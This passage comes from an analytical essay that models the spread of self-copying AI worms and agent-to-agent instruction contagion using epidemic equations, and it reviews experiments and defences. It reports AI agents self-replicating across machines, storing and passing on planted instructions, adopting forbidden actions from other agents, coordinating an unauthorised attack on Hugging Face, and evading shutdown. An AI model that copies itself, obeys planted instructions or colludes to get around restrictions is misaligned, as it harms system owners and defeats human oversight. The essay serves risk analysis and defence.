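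One chain did run from start to finish without help. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped it there. They had prepared only one target for each copy, so the chain was a straight line and we can learn nothing about an outbreak from its growth curve. Each target was also easy, with a single flaw and no defences, and the researchers had instructed the agents to copy themselves.

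### Instructions passed between agents

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenClaw, a free program for running personal AI agents that can talk to one another in group chats and on forums. It reports 2,250 trials with five language models on an isolated test system. A trial succeeded only if the receiving agent permanently stored an instruction from an infected agent, acted on it after a restart and passed it on. Overall, 63 per cent of trials succeeded, with rates ranging from 40 per cent for Kimi-K2.5 to 84 per cent for Minimax-M2.5. The infected agent had up to three attempts in each trial. On the first attempt alone, the rates ranged from 22 to 62 per cent.

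The researchers also let the instruction pass along chains of up to five further agents. When it was stored in a fixed file or web page, the average chain was more than four agents long. When the agents had to write it out themselves, the wording gradually changed and the average fell to three.

No experiment involved a large population, so Zhang and colleagues estimated what would happen in one by putting their measured success rates into an SIS model. In each round of interaction (a "cycle"), a share of the model's infected agents is cleaned.

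| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of infecting a contact | 40% to 84%, depending on the language model | Measured on the test system |
| Number of agents | 40,000 | OpenClaw's own usage data, April 2026 |
| Share of agents that are vulnerable | All | Assumed |
| Contacts per infected agent per cycle | 5 | Assumed |
| Infected agents cleaned per cycle | 5% or 50% | Assumed |
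| Protection after cleaning | None | Assumed |

If p is the chance of infecting a contact and c the share cleaned per cycle, the model uses

β = ln(1 + 5p)

γ = −ln(1 − c)

and the infected share settles at the SIS equilibrium, 1 − γ/β. For p = 0.84 and c = 0.05, β is 1.65 and γ is 0.051, which gives 97 per cent. Across the five language models, the projection gives 95 to 97 per cent infected if people clean 5 per cent of infected agents per cycle, and 37 to 58 per cent if they clean half.

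The first of these results depends very little on the measured success rates. It is largely determined by the number of contacts and the speed of cleaning, both of which the researchers chose. At 5 per cent cleaning, an agent stays infected for 20 cycles on average and has 100 contacts in that time, so almost any success rate gives a very high equilibrium. With p = 0.04, a tenth of the lowest measured rate, the formula still gives 72 per cent.

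According to Zhang and colleagues' formula, with five contacts per cycle, the infection dies out if people clean more than 67 per cent of infected agents per cycle for the most resistant model, or 81 per cent for the least resistant. Whether people could do that depends on how long a cycle lasts, which could be a minute or a day. The formula therefore supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that frequent cleaning alone cannot prevent an outbreak on this scale.

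(The paper's estimates of speed also disagree. One passage has Minimax agents near saturation after about five cycles, another after seven or eight. Each infected agent causes at most 4.2 new infections per cycle, so an outbreak that starts from one agent can reach only about 3,800 of the 40,000 in five cycles. The longer estimate fits the model.)

Real spread would probably be slower than the trials suggest. Zhang and colleagues point out that other messages would compete for an agent's attention, people might notice odd requests, and some owners change the default settings. However, the success rate could understate spread because it counts only agents that acted on the instruction, and some passed it on without acting. Kimi-K2.5 passed it on in 55 per cent of trials. Using that figure instead of the 40 per cent success rate raises its projected equilibrium under 50 per cent cleaning from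 37 to 48 per cent.

OpenClaw already has a setting that keeps an agent's tools in a separate, temporary workspace, and turning it on stopped the infection in every trial. Zhang and colleagues checked 82 readable configuration files that OpenClaw users had published online, and none had the setting switched on.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured spread through whole groups of agents instead of projecting it. Each simulated person had an assistant with a private memory. The assistants could not contact one another, so an instruction could spread only when one assistant wrote it into a file and another read that file. In the largest test, the researchers simulated groups of 30 people for up to 60 time steps and planted three infected files in each group. They ran three such groups with each of four language models.

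The instruction reached 90 to 100 per cent of assistants using GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 77 to 97 per cent of those using Kimi-K2.6, and 60 to 80 per cent of those using GPT-5.6 Luna. In smaller groups of 3 to 12 assistants, with a single infected file, the average share reached ranged from 38 per cent for Luna to 98 per cent for DeepSeek.

A minority of assistants did most of the spreading. Of the 318 that became infected in the large groups, 53 per cent infected nobody, while the most prolific fifth caused 69 per cent of the traceable infections. One file was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it. Cleaning the assistant's memory would not have removed that file, so the file itself behaved like an infected host.

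To reach these high percentages, the researchers tuned the wording separately for each language model, which took 109 trial runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for Luna. They gave up on a fifth model, Grok 4.6, after 571 runs because of the cost. They also ran an outside server that restored the instruction whenever an assistant had garbled it. Without that server, in a test on one other model, a single infected file led to full infection of only 21 per cent of assistants. The researchers also chose which assistants shared files with each other, so that outbreaks in the large groups would neither die out at once nor trivially reach every assistant.

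### Strategies that one agent takes up from another

Bad behaviour can spread between AI agents even if nobody writes a self-copying instruction. An agent that would rarely think of breaking a rule on its own may break it once another agent has begun. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested this at Tencent, the Chinese technology company, with 20 invented workplace tasks and four language models.

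On normal tasks, the agents carried out a forbidden action in 0 to 5 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When an agent took over unfinished work from another agent that was about to break a rule, the rate was 40 to 95 per cent. Across the four models, there was one harmful outcome in 80 normal tasks and 55 in 80 takeovers.

Part of that increase is unrelated to contagion, since the agents complied in 32 of 80 cases when the researchers asked them outright to do the same harmful things. Taking over another agent's work raised the rate of harm by 5 to 45 percentage points above the rate for direct requests. The model with the highest rate after exposure, 95 per cent, had obeyed 90 per cent of the direct requests. The effect also depended on seeing nearly all of the earlier agent's work. In a follow-up with two of the models, the researchers cut the record off a quarter, half or three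 quarters of the way through, and the rate of harm fell to between 0 and 20 per cent.

Wu and colleagues tested a single handover, using records that a modified model had produced for the experiment, and did not check whether the second agent would pass the strategy to a third. They say their results do not "demonstrate an autonomous cascade". Each model attempted each task only once per condition, and a model with no harmful outcomes in 20 normal tasks could still have a true rate of up to about 14 per cent. We therefore cannot estimate from this experiment how often such a chain would start by itself.

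The paper also sets out an epidemic model with susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered agents. In its simplest form, R0 is the number of agents to which an infected agent hands its work before it recovers, multiplied by the chance that each of them adopts the strategy. If that chance were 40 to 95 per cent, between one and 2.5 handovers would bring R0 to 1. But Wu and colleagues warn against calculating R0 from a test of one handover, and they did not measure how many handovers occur. Unlike recovered hosts in an SIR model, an agent that recovers by being reset can become susceptible again.

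### Do the curves look like SIR, SI or SIS?

None of these experiments let infected hosts recover with lasting protection, so none could have shown hosts escaping infection as they do in the SIR model. Nobody cleaned the machines in the Toronto network. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, nearly every infected assistant still had the instruction in its memory up to 15 time steps later. Zhang and colleagues found the infection still in place after five restarts in all 90 trials where they checked. Without intervention, these infections follow the assumptions of the SI model. The SIS pattern appears only in the AgentWorm projection, because it assumes that people clean agents without protecting them from reinfection.

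Infections in *Share-Borne AI Virus* rose roughly in a straight line, by about one new assistant every two time steps, rather than along the SI model's stretched S. They then levelled off in the groups that used Luna. The paper attributes the straight line to how rarely an uninfected assistant came across an infected file. The small size of the group probably matters too. Early cases infected 1.66 others each on average, typically after about ten time steps. At that rate, three first cases would lead to 5 more, then 8, then 14, which adds up to the whole group of 30, so exponential growth would run out of hosts almost as soon as anyone could recognise it.

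Assistants infected in time steps 16 to 30 infected an average of 0.4 to 0.9 others each. The researchers call this fall below 1 the classic epidemic shape, but it would happen even if no assistant recovered. Under any model, if three first cases lead to the infection of all 30 assistants, the 30 have caused 27 infections, an average of 0.9 each.

The totals are a little more informative. The next table compares them with the totals predicted by putting the early reproduction numbers into the final-size relation, adjusted for a start with 3 of 30 hosts infected (z = 1 − 0.9·exp(−R0·z)).

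| Language model | Others infected by each early case | Ever infected, SIR formula | Ever infected, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.3 | 58% | 60–80% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.6 | 70% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 | 71% | 90–100% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.1 | 85% | 77–97% |

For GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the instruction reached many more assistants than the SIR formula predicts, as expected if infected hosts and files never stop being infectious. The formula fits the Kimi-K2.6 results, although no hosts recovered in those runs either. Neither result is strong evidence, because each reproduction number comes from only 19 to 30 early cases, and competition for the same few hosts had already lowered it.

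Across the 12 large runs, 42 of the 360 assistants never became infected. Of these, 25 never read a file that the researchers had identified as infected. The other 17 read at least one but did not take up the instruction, and 15 of those used Luna. So some assistants escaped because the simulated schedule ended before they read an infected file, and others because they resisted.

### Has anything like this happened outside a laboratory?

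Some elements of self-copying AI have appeared outside controlled experiments. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts that appeared within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and carried instructions aimed at AI readers. The count doesn't show how many agents obeyed the posts or passed them on. The same paper cites a September 2026 OpenAI report that self-copying instructions had emerged while the company was training its models to withstand attacks. OpenAI saw no effect beyond the simulated tools it used in training.

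The largest case involves the spread of strategies. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the investigation that Wu and colleagues cite, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Separately, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on a public wiki, including answers to tasks and ways around restrictions.

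We can't treat 700 out of 1,200 as a final size of 58 per cent, since we don't know which agents joined because of what others had written and which would have attacked anyway. Wu and colleagues note that the agents might have found the same board through information in their shared tasks, or independently of one another. They report that the agents exchanged messages and coordinated their actions, but mention no agent that installed a copy of itself on a new machine.

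## Which kind of outbreak would self-copying AI resemble?

An infected machine doesn't recover by itself, so self-copying AI that nobody opposed would follow the SI pattern and eventually reach every machine it could infect. If people removed copies quickly and repaired machines for good, the outbreak would instead look like an SIR epidemic or never grow. If they cleaned machines without closing the way in, it would settle into the SIS pattern. Nobody has measured how fast the AI would copy itself, or how fast people would remove it, outside a laboratory.

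### The argument from past outbreaks

Past outbreaks are somewhat reassuring. Plague, influenza and Covid-19 all subsided while many people were still uninfected. Slammer infected nearly every vulnerable machine, but almost all other machines on the internet were immune to it. These outbreaks had little in common and stopped for different reasons, including immunity, quarantine, patches, incompatible software and a web address that happened to shut WannaCry down. Someone could expect self-copying AI to stop short too without knowing which obstacle will stop it, because it would be surprising if so many possible obstacles all failed at once.

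The security specialist Heinemeyer makes a narrower version of this argument in Raconteur's *AI worms what your cybersecurity team needs to know*. He thinks governments may already have built AI worms in secret, but that an attacker could use such a weapon only once, because people would then "immunise themselves against it by creating counter technologies".

The record of past outbreaks is reassuring only if the causes that left some hosts uninfected also apply to self-copying AI, and each cause has to be checked separately. People who recover from influenza are immune because they have immune systems, and computers have nothing equivalent. Most machines escaped Slammer because they didn't run the one program it attacked, which offers less protection against a worm that can look for other flaws. Heinemeyer's argument depends on people building defences and installing them in time.

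### How fast would people remove the copies?

Patients recover or die even without treatment, but a machine that carries a working copy of an AI system stays infected until someone cleans it, isolates it or switches it off, or until the hardware fails. The removal rate γ therefore depends mostly on what people do. Wu and colleagues' model of AI agents likewise counts quarantines and resets as removal, along with an agent's own return to safe behaviour.

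Suppose that 100,000 machines are vulnerable, that copies find them at random, and that each copy infects one more machine every two days while nearly all are still uninfected (β = 0.5 a day). This β is an assumption, but a plausible one, since the Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of its 33 machines, which on the SI curve would require a β of about 0.7. The table starts from one infected machine and, where R0 is above 1, leaves out outbreaks that die out early by chance.

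| Average time until removal | R0 | Ever infected, if repair protects for good | Infected at any one time in the long run, if repair doesn't protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 | about 2 | 0 |
| 3 days | 1.5 | 58,300 | 33,300 |
| 10 days | 5 | 99,300 | 80,000 |
| Never | – | 100,000 | 100,000 |

If removal takes one day, the outbreak fails. When all hosts are alike, Wu and colleagues' formula for the expected total number of infections when R0 is below 1 reduces to 1/(1 − R0), which is two machines here. If removal takes three days, about 41,700 machines avoid infection by chance, as in an ordinary SIR epidemic. If it takes ten days, only about 700 do, and the result is hard to tell from an SI outbreak.

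The dividing line is two days, the time one copy needs to infect another machine, and faster copying would lower it. In the experiments of Air and colleagues, each successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes. If only 19 per cent of attempts succeed and failed attempts take as long, a copy needs roughly three to five hours to produce another. Air and colleagues contrast their copying times with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant. If each copy kept spreading for 10 days at that rate, R0 would be about 45 to 90, and practically every vulnerable machine would be infected.

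That calculation almost certainly exaggerates the spread, because the researchers gave each copy the address of an easy target. They think finding suitable machines would probably be the main bottleneck on the real internet, but they didn't test this.

Detection could also be faster than 10 days. The larger Qwen model that Air and colleagues used takes up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times the size of Slammer. Sending it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes more than two and a half hours. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expect such transfers to produce a lot of suspicious traffic on a monitored network. Lahav, another specialist, says in The New York Times' *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) that strange behaviour can set off security defences, though he also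 expects AI to keep improving.

Air and colleagues reply that companies that work with AI move large models around all the time, and that their agents used several transfer methods. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would have helped the Toronto worm hide. It contacted other machines through unusual network ports and reused stolen passwords systematically, which gave defenders clear signs to look for. A real attacker could tell the language model to avoid such signs or delete records of them. No experiment has shown how well that would work against professional defenders.

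Removal times also vary widely between machines, which an average doesn't show. Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, mentions coffee shops and rarely used laptops in The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*. Human attackers seldom bothered with such targets, but an autonomous program could use them to attack other machines. Their owners are also the least likely to notice an infection. A bank might remove copies within hours, while copies on neglected machines could last for years, as Conficker did.

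### Would a repaired machine stay safe?

A patch works like lifelong immunity against a worm with one exploit, but it may close only one of the ways in for a program that can try several. Guan and colleagues say that surviving copies of their worm can take over cleaned machines again. This is a reasonable inference from the design, but they didn't observe it because nobody cleaned any machines during their experiment.

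Stolen passwords make reinfection more likely. The Toronto copies shared the passwords they found, so one copy could log in to a machine with a password that another had stolen elsewhere. Reinstalling the machine's software wouldn't prevent this if its owner kept the old password. The University of Toronto notes in *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* that weak passwords and careless set-ups are human errors that no patch can fix.

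The worm also rewrote its own code several times after an attack or an attempt to copy itself had failed. The changes Guan and colleagues describe were repairs, and there is no evidence yet that they made later copies harder to recognise. If changes that did so were common, a security program that recognised one version might miss the next, much as people with immunity to a virus can catch it again after it mutates.

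The column of the table that applies depends on whether cleaned machines become vulnerable again. If infections are removed after three days and the repairs last, the outbreak ends after reaching 58,300 machines. If the repairs don't last, the infection never ends and eventually reaches nearly all the machines.

### Can the program enlarge its set of targets?

In the SIR and SI models, the hosts that can be infected are known at the start. For Slammer that was realistic. Suppose instead that a program knows 20 kinds of weakness, and that each kind is present on 10 per cent of machines, independently of the others. A worm that exploits one of them can infect 10 per cent of machines at most. A program that can exploit all 20 can infect

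1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

or 88 per cent. If the copies search at random, β also rises almost ninefold, because nearly nine times as many of the machines they try are vulnerable. In reality weaknesses cluster, since an organisation that neglects its passwords probably neglects its patches too, so the true share would be lower than 88 per cent.

New flaws also appear after an outbreak begins, much as births supply new susceptible children. The Toronto worm gained administrator control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines whose flaws had become public after the language model's training. For two of these flaws, it needed only one document with published instructions. In *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026), a specialist named Vazdar says that fixing a single flaw is no longer enough.

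Papernot's claim that "no system is immune" goes further than the evidence. Even in the Toronto network, where every machine was vulnerable, the worm failed to take control of about ten machines in an average run. Variety slowed it down, as fewer than half of its attempts succeeded when it had to work out the structure of an unfamiliar website or gain higher privileges on a Windows machine, compared with 72 per cent for the easiest category. Most failures came from faulty code, which better language models would presumably write less often.

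In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) identify a different bottleneck. They concluded that worms that destroy or encrypt data on a very large scale depend on "elite exploits", which are attacks on widely used software that need no action by the user and give the attacker extensive control. WannaCry and NotPetya, a destructive worm that appeared weeks later, both relied on exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group of hackers had leaked.

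This doesn't contradict the Toronto result, because the two studies concern different kinds of outbreak. Common weaknesses may be enough for a slow spread through badly maintained networks, but reaching millions of well-maintained machines within a day probably still requires an exceptional exploit.

It is uncertain how long such exploits will remain rare. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti asked small groups of security experts and forecasters when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. The median expert said 2031 and the median forecaster said 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos model has since shown much greater skill at developing exploits.

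### Do the copies need scarce machines?

A worm like Slammer could run on any machine it could break into, but few servers on the open internet have a graphics processor powerful enough to run a capable language model. Jeff Watkins, an AI specialist, told Live Science that a model as powerful as Mythos could not feasibly copy itself currently because of the resources it would need.

Guan and colleagues answer that most copies can rely on a model running elsewhere. In their network, only 5 of the 33 machines were supposed to have a suitable processor. The main experiment didn't test whether the worm could set up the model on those five, but in a separate test the worm installed a complete copy of itself, including the language model, in 69 per cent of 32 attempts.

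Defenders might therefore end a large outbreak by finding the few machines that run the model. The worm's survival depends on how many new machines with suitable processors it captures for each one it loses. If that number stays below 1, the outbreak eventually fails, however many other machines the worm has infected.

Attackers could get around this by stealing access to commercial AI services. But the providers could cut off the stolen accounts, which would restore some of the central control that a worm with its own model avoids.

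The shortage may also ease. Air and colleagues found that a Qwen model small enough for a single processor succeeded more often than a larger one that needed two. If capable models keep shrinking and more companies buy graphics processors, a lack of hardware will protect fewer machines each year.

### What if the copies do not search at random?

In the basic SIR model, infected hosts waste more and more contacts on hosts that are already infected or immune. A program that keeps track of its targets can avoid much of this waste. Each copy of the Toronto worm reserved a machine before attacking it, and new copies received a list of the targets that remained.

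Take the extreme case, in which each copy always finds a susceptible machine as quickly as it did at the start. The equations become

S′ = −βI

I′ = βI − γI

until no susceptible machine is left. If β is greater than γ, the number of infected machines keeps growing until that happens. There is no herd immunity threshold, and any R0 above 1 leads to saturation. With removal after three days, the example outbreak would infect all 100,000 machines instead of 58,300. Removal after one day would still stop it at about two.

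Real coordination would fall short of this. Infections in the Toronto network rose roughly in a straight line, then slowed because the remaining machines were harder to infect. A list of targets is also little use if the copies cannot reach them. Every machine in that network could contact every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case.

Dividing a network into segments can limit an outbreak even when it infects every machine in each segment it enters. Suppose 10,000 machines are split into 100 segments of 100, and each infected machine has a 0.5 per cent chance of spreading the infection to another segment before somebody removes its copy. A fully infected segment then infects 0.5 others on average, so an outbreak that starts in one segment reaches about two in all, or 200 machines. This protection depends on people removing the copies, because a copy that stays in place indefinitely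 has unlimited time to find a way into another segment.

Several of the specialists who responded to the Toronto study expect real networks to resist spread in this way. In TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, Trevor Horwitz, head of security at TrustNet, says that inconsistent configurations, old systems and security tools make spreading harder than in a laboratory. Mike Wilkes, head of security at Aikido Security, sees no need for panic and recommends familiar measures such as segmenting networks, removing default passwords and watching for unusual use of graphics processors. But he also says that known flaws survive in neglected old systems. Inconsistent and outdated systems may therefore slow a worm in one part of a company and let it in through another.

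### Does it matter that there is no off switch?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in 2024. According to Air and colleagues, it treated AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat. At the time, no AI system could complete every step. Air and colleagues extend the idea to their own results and write that there is "no single off switch" once an agent starts replicating outside its original infrastructure.

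WannaCry's off switch, which Halstead and Righetti describe as accidental, halted the attack after seven hours. No company could shut down every copy of a language model that anyone can download. Guan and colleagues conclude that safety controls at AI companies could not stop a worm like theirs.

But human diseases have no off switch either, yet vaccination eradicated smallpox. Defenders can end an outbreak by repairing machines one at a time, as long as they bring the average number of further copies each copy produces below one. Without an off switch, they can't stop every copy at once, so the outcome depends on how quickly they repair machines.

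Keeping R0 below 1 limits the size of each outbreak but doesn't limit how many outbreaks start. In the example with removal after one day, 1,000 releases would still infect about 2,000 machines. Heinemeyer expects governments to be the likely source of AI worms, because the police of every country would pursue anyone who released one. Halstead and Righetti note that individual hackers regularly released large worms between 1998 and 2005, and they think many people would do so again if AI made it easy.

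An AI system might also start an outbreak on its own initiative, which was METR's concern. Papernot stresses that a person launched the Toronto worm. The UK's AI Security Institute found that success rates on self-replication tasks rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, but it saw no spontaneous attempts. Even if only one agent task in 100,000 started an outbreak, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one outbreak in 100,000 tasks.

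AI companies have given self-replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy originally required stricter safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously. The 2024 version reduced this to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from the relevant thresholds. OpenAI moved self-replication to a research category, so the capability no longer affects whether the company releases a model.

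### Could defenders use the same technology?

David Lie, a computer scientist who reviewed the Toronto paper but didn't help build the worm, told The New York Times that more people should have access to powerful models so they can use them to fix flaws. Guan and colleagues also suggest adapting their worm to find and patch weaknesses.

In the model of a race between infection and protection, the number of machines infected depends on the ratio of the two rates. If AI made both attack and repair ten times faster, the same number of machines would be infected in a tenth of the time. Defenders gain only if AI speeds up repair more than attack. They can start before an outbreak, but attackers don't have to test whether a change will break a hospital's software, and Papernot notes that people often fail to install fixes that are already available.

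Halstead and Righetti asked respondents about giving trusted defenders a four-month head start before the public could download a powerful model. The median expert and the median forecaster both thought this would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Some doubted that four months would be enough.

### Infected machines are not harmed people

Two rules hold in a human epidemic, where the hosts are people, but not in a computer outbreak. The number killed is the number infected times the fatality f, and someone who escapes infection cannot die of the disease.

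A program could infect every vulnerable computer without killing anyone. Slammer came close to infecting every computer vulnerable to it, but did not damage the data on their disks. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. They think either worm could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion with modest changes to its code. There is no standard way to convert these estimates of economic loss into deaths.

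An outbreak can also harm people whose own computers are never infected. WannaCry disrupted hospitals in Britain's National Health Service, and a patient whose treatment was delayed could have suffered serious harm even if her own phone and laptop were never at risk. People who depend on an infected power company or water supplier could be harmed in the same way.

The number of infected machines can therefore be a poor guide to the danger. A million infected cameras might only pass messages between copies, while a single copy controlling critical equipment could kill people. If an AI system set out to harm people, it would need only the machines that gave it the means, and the uninfected computers would not stop it.
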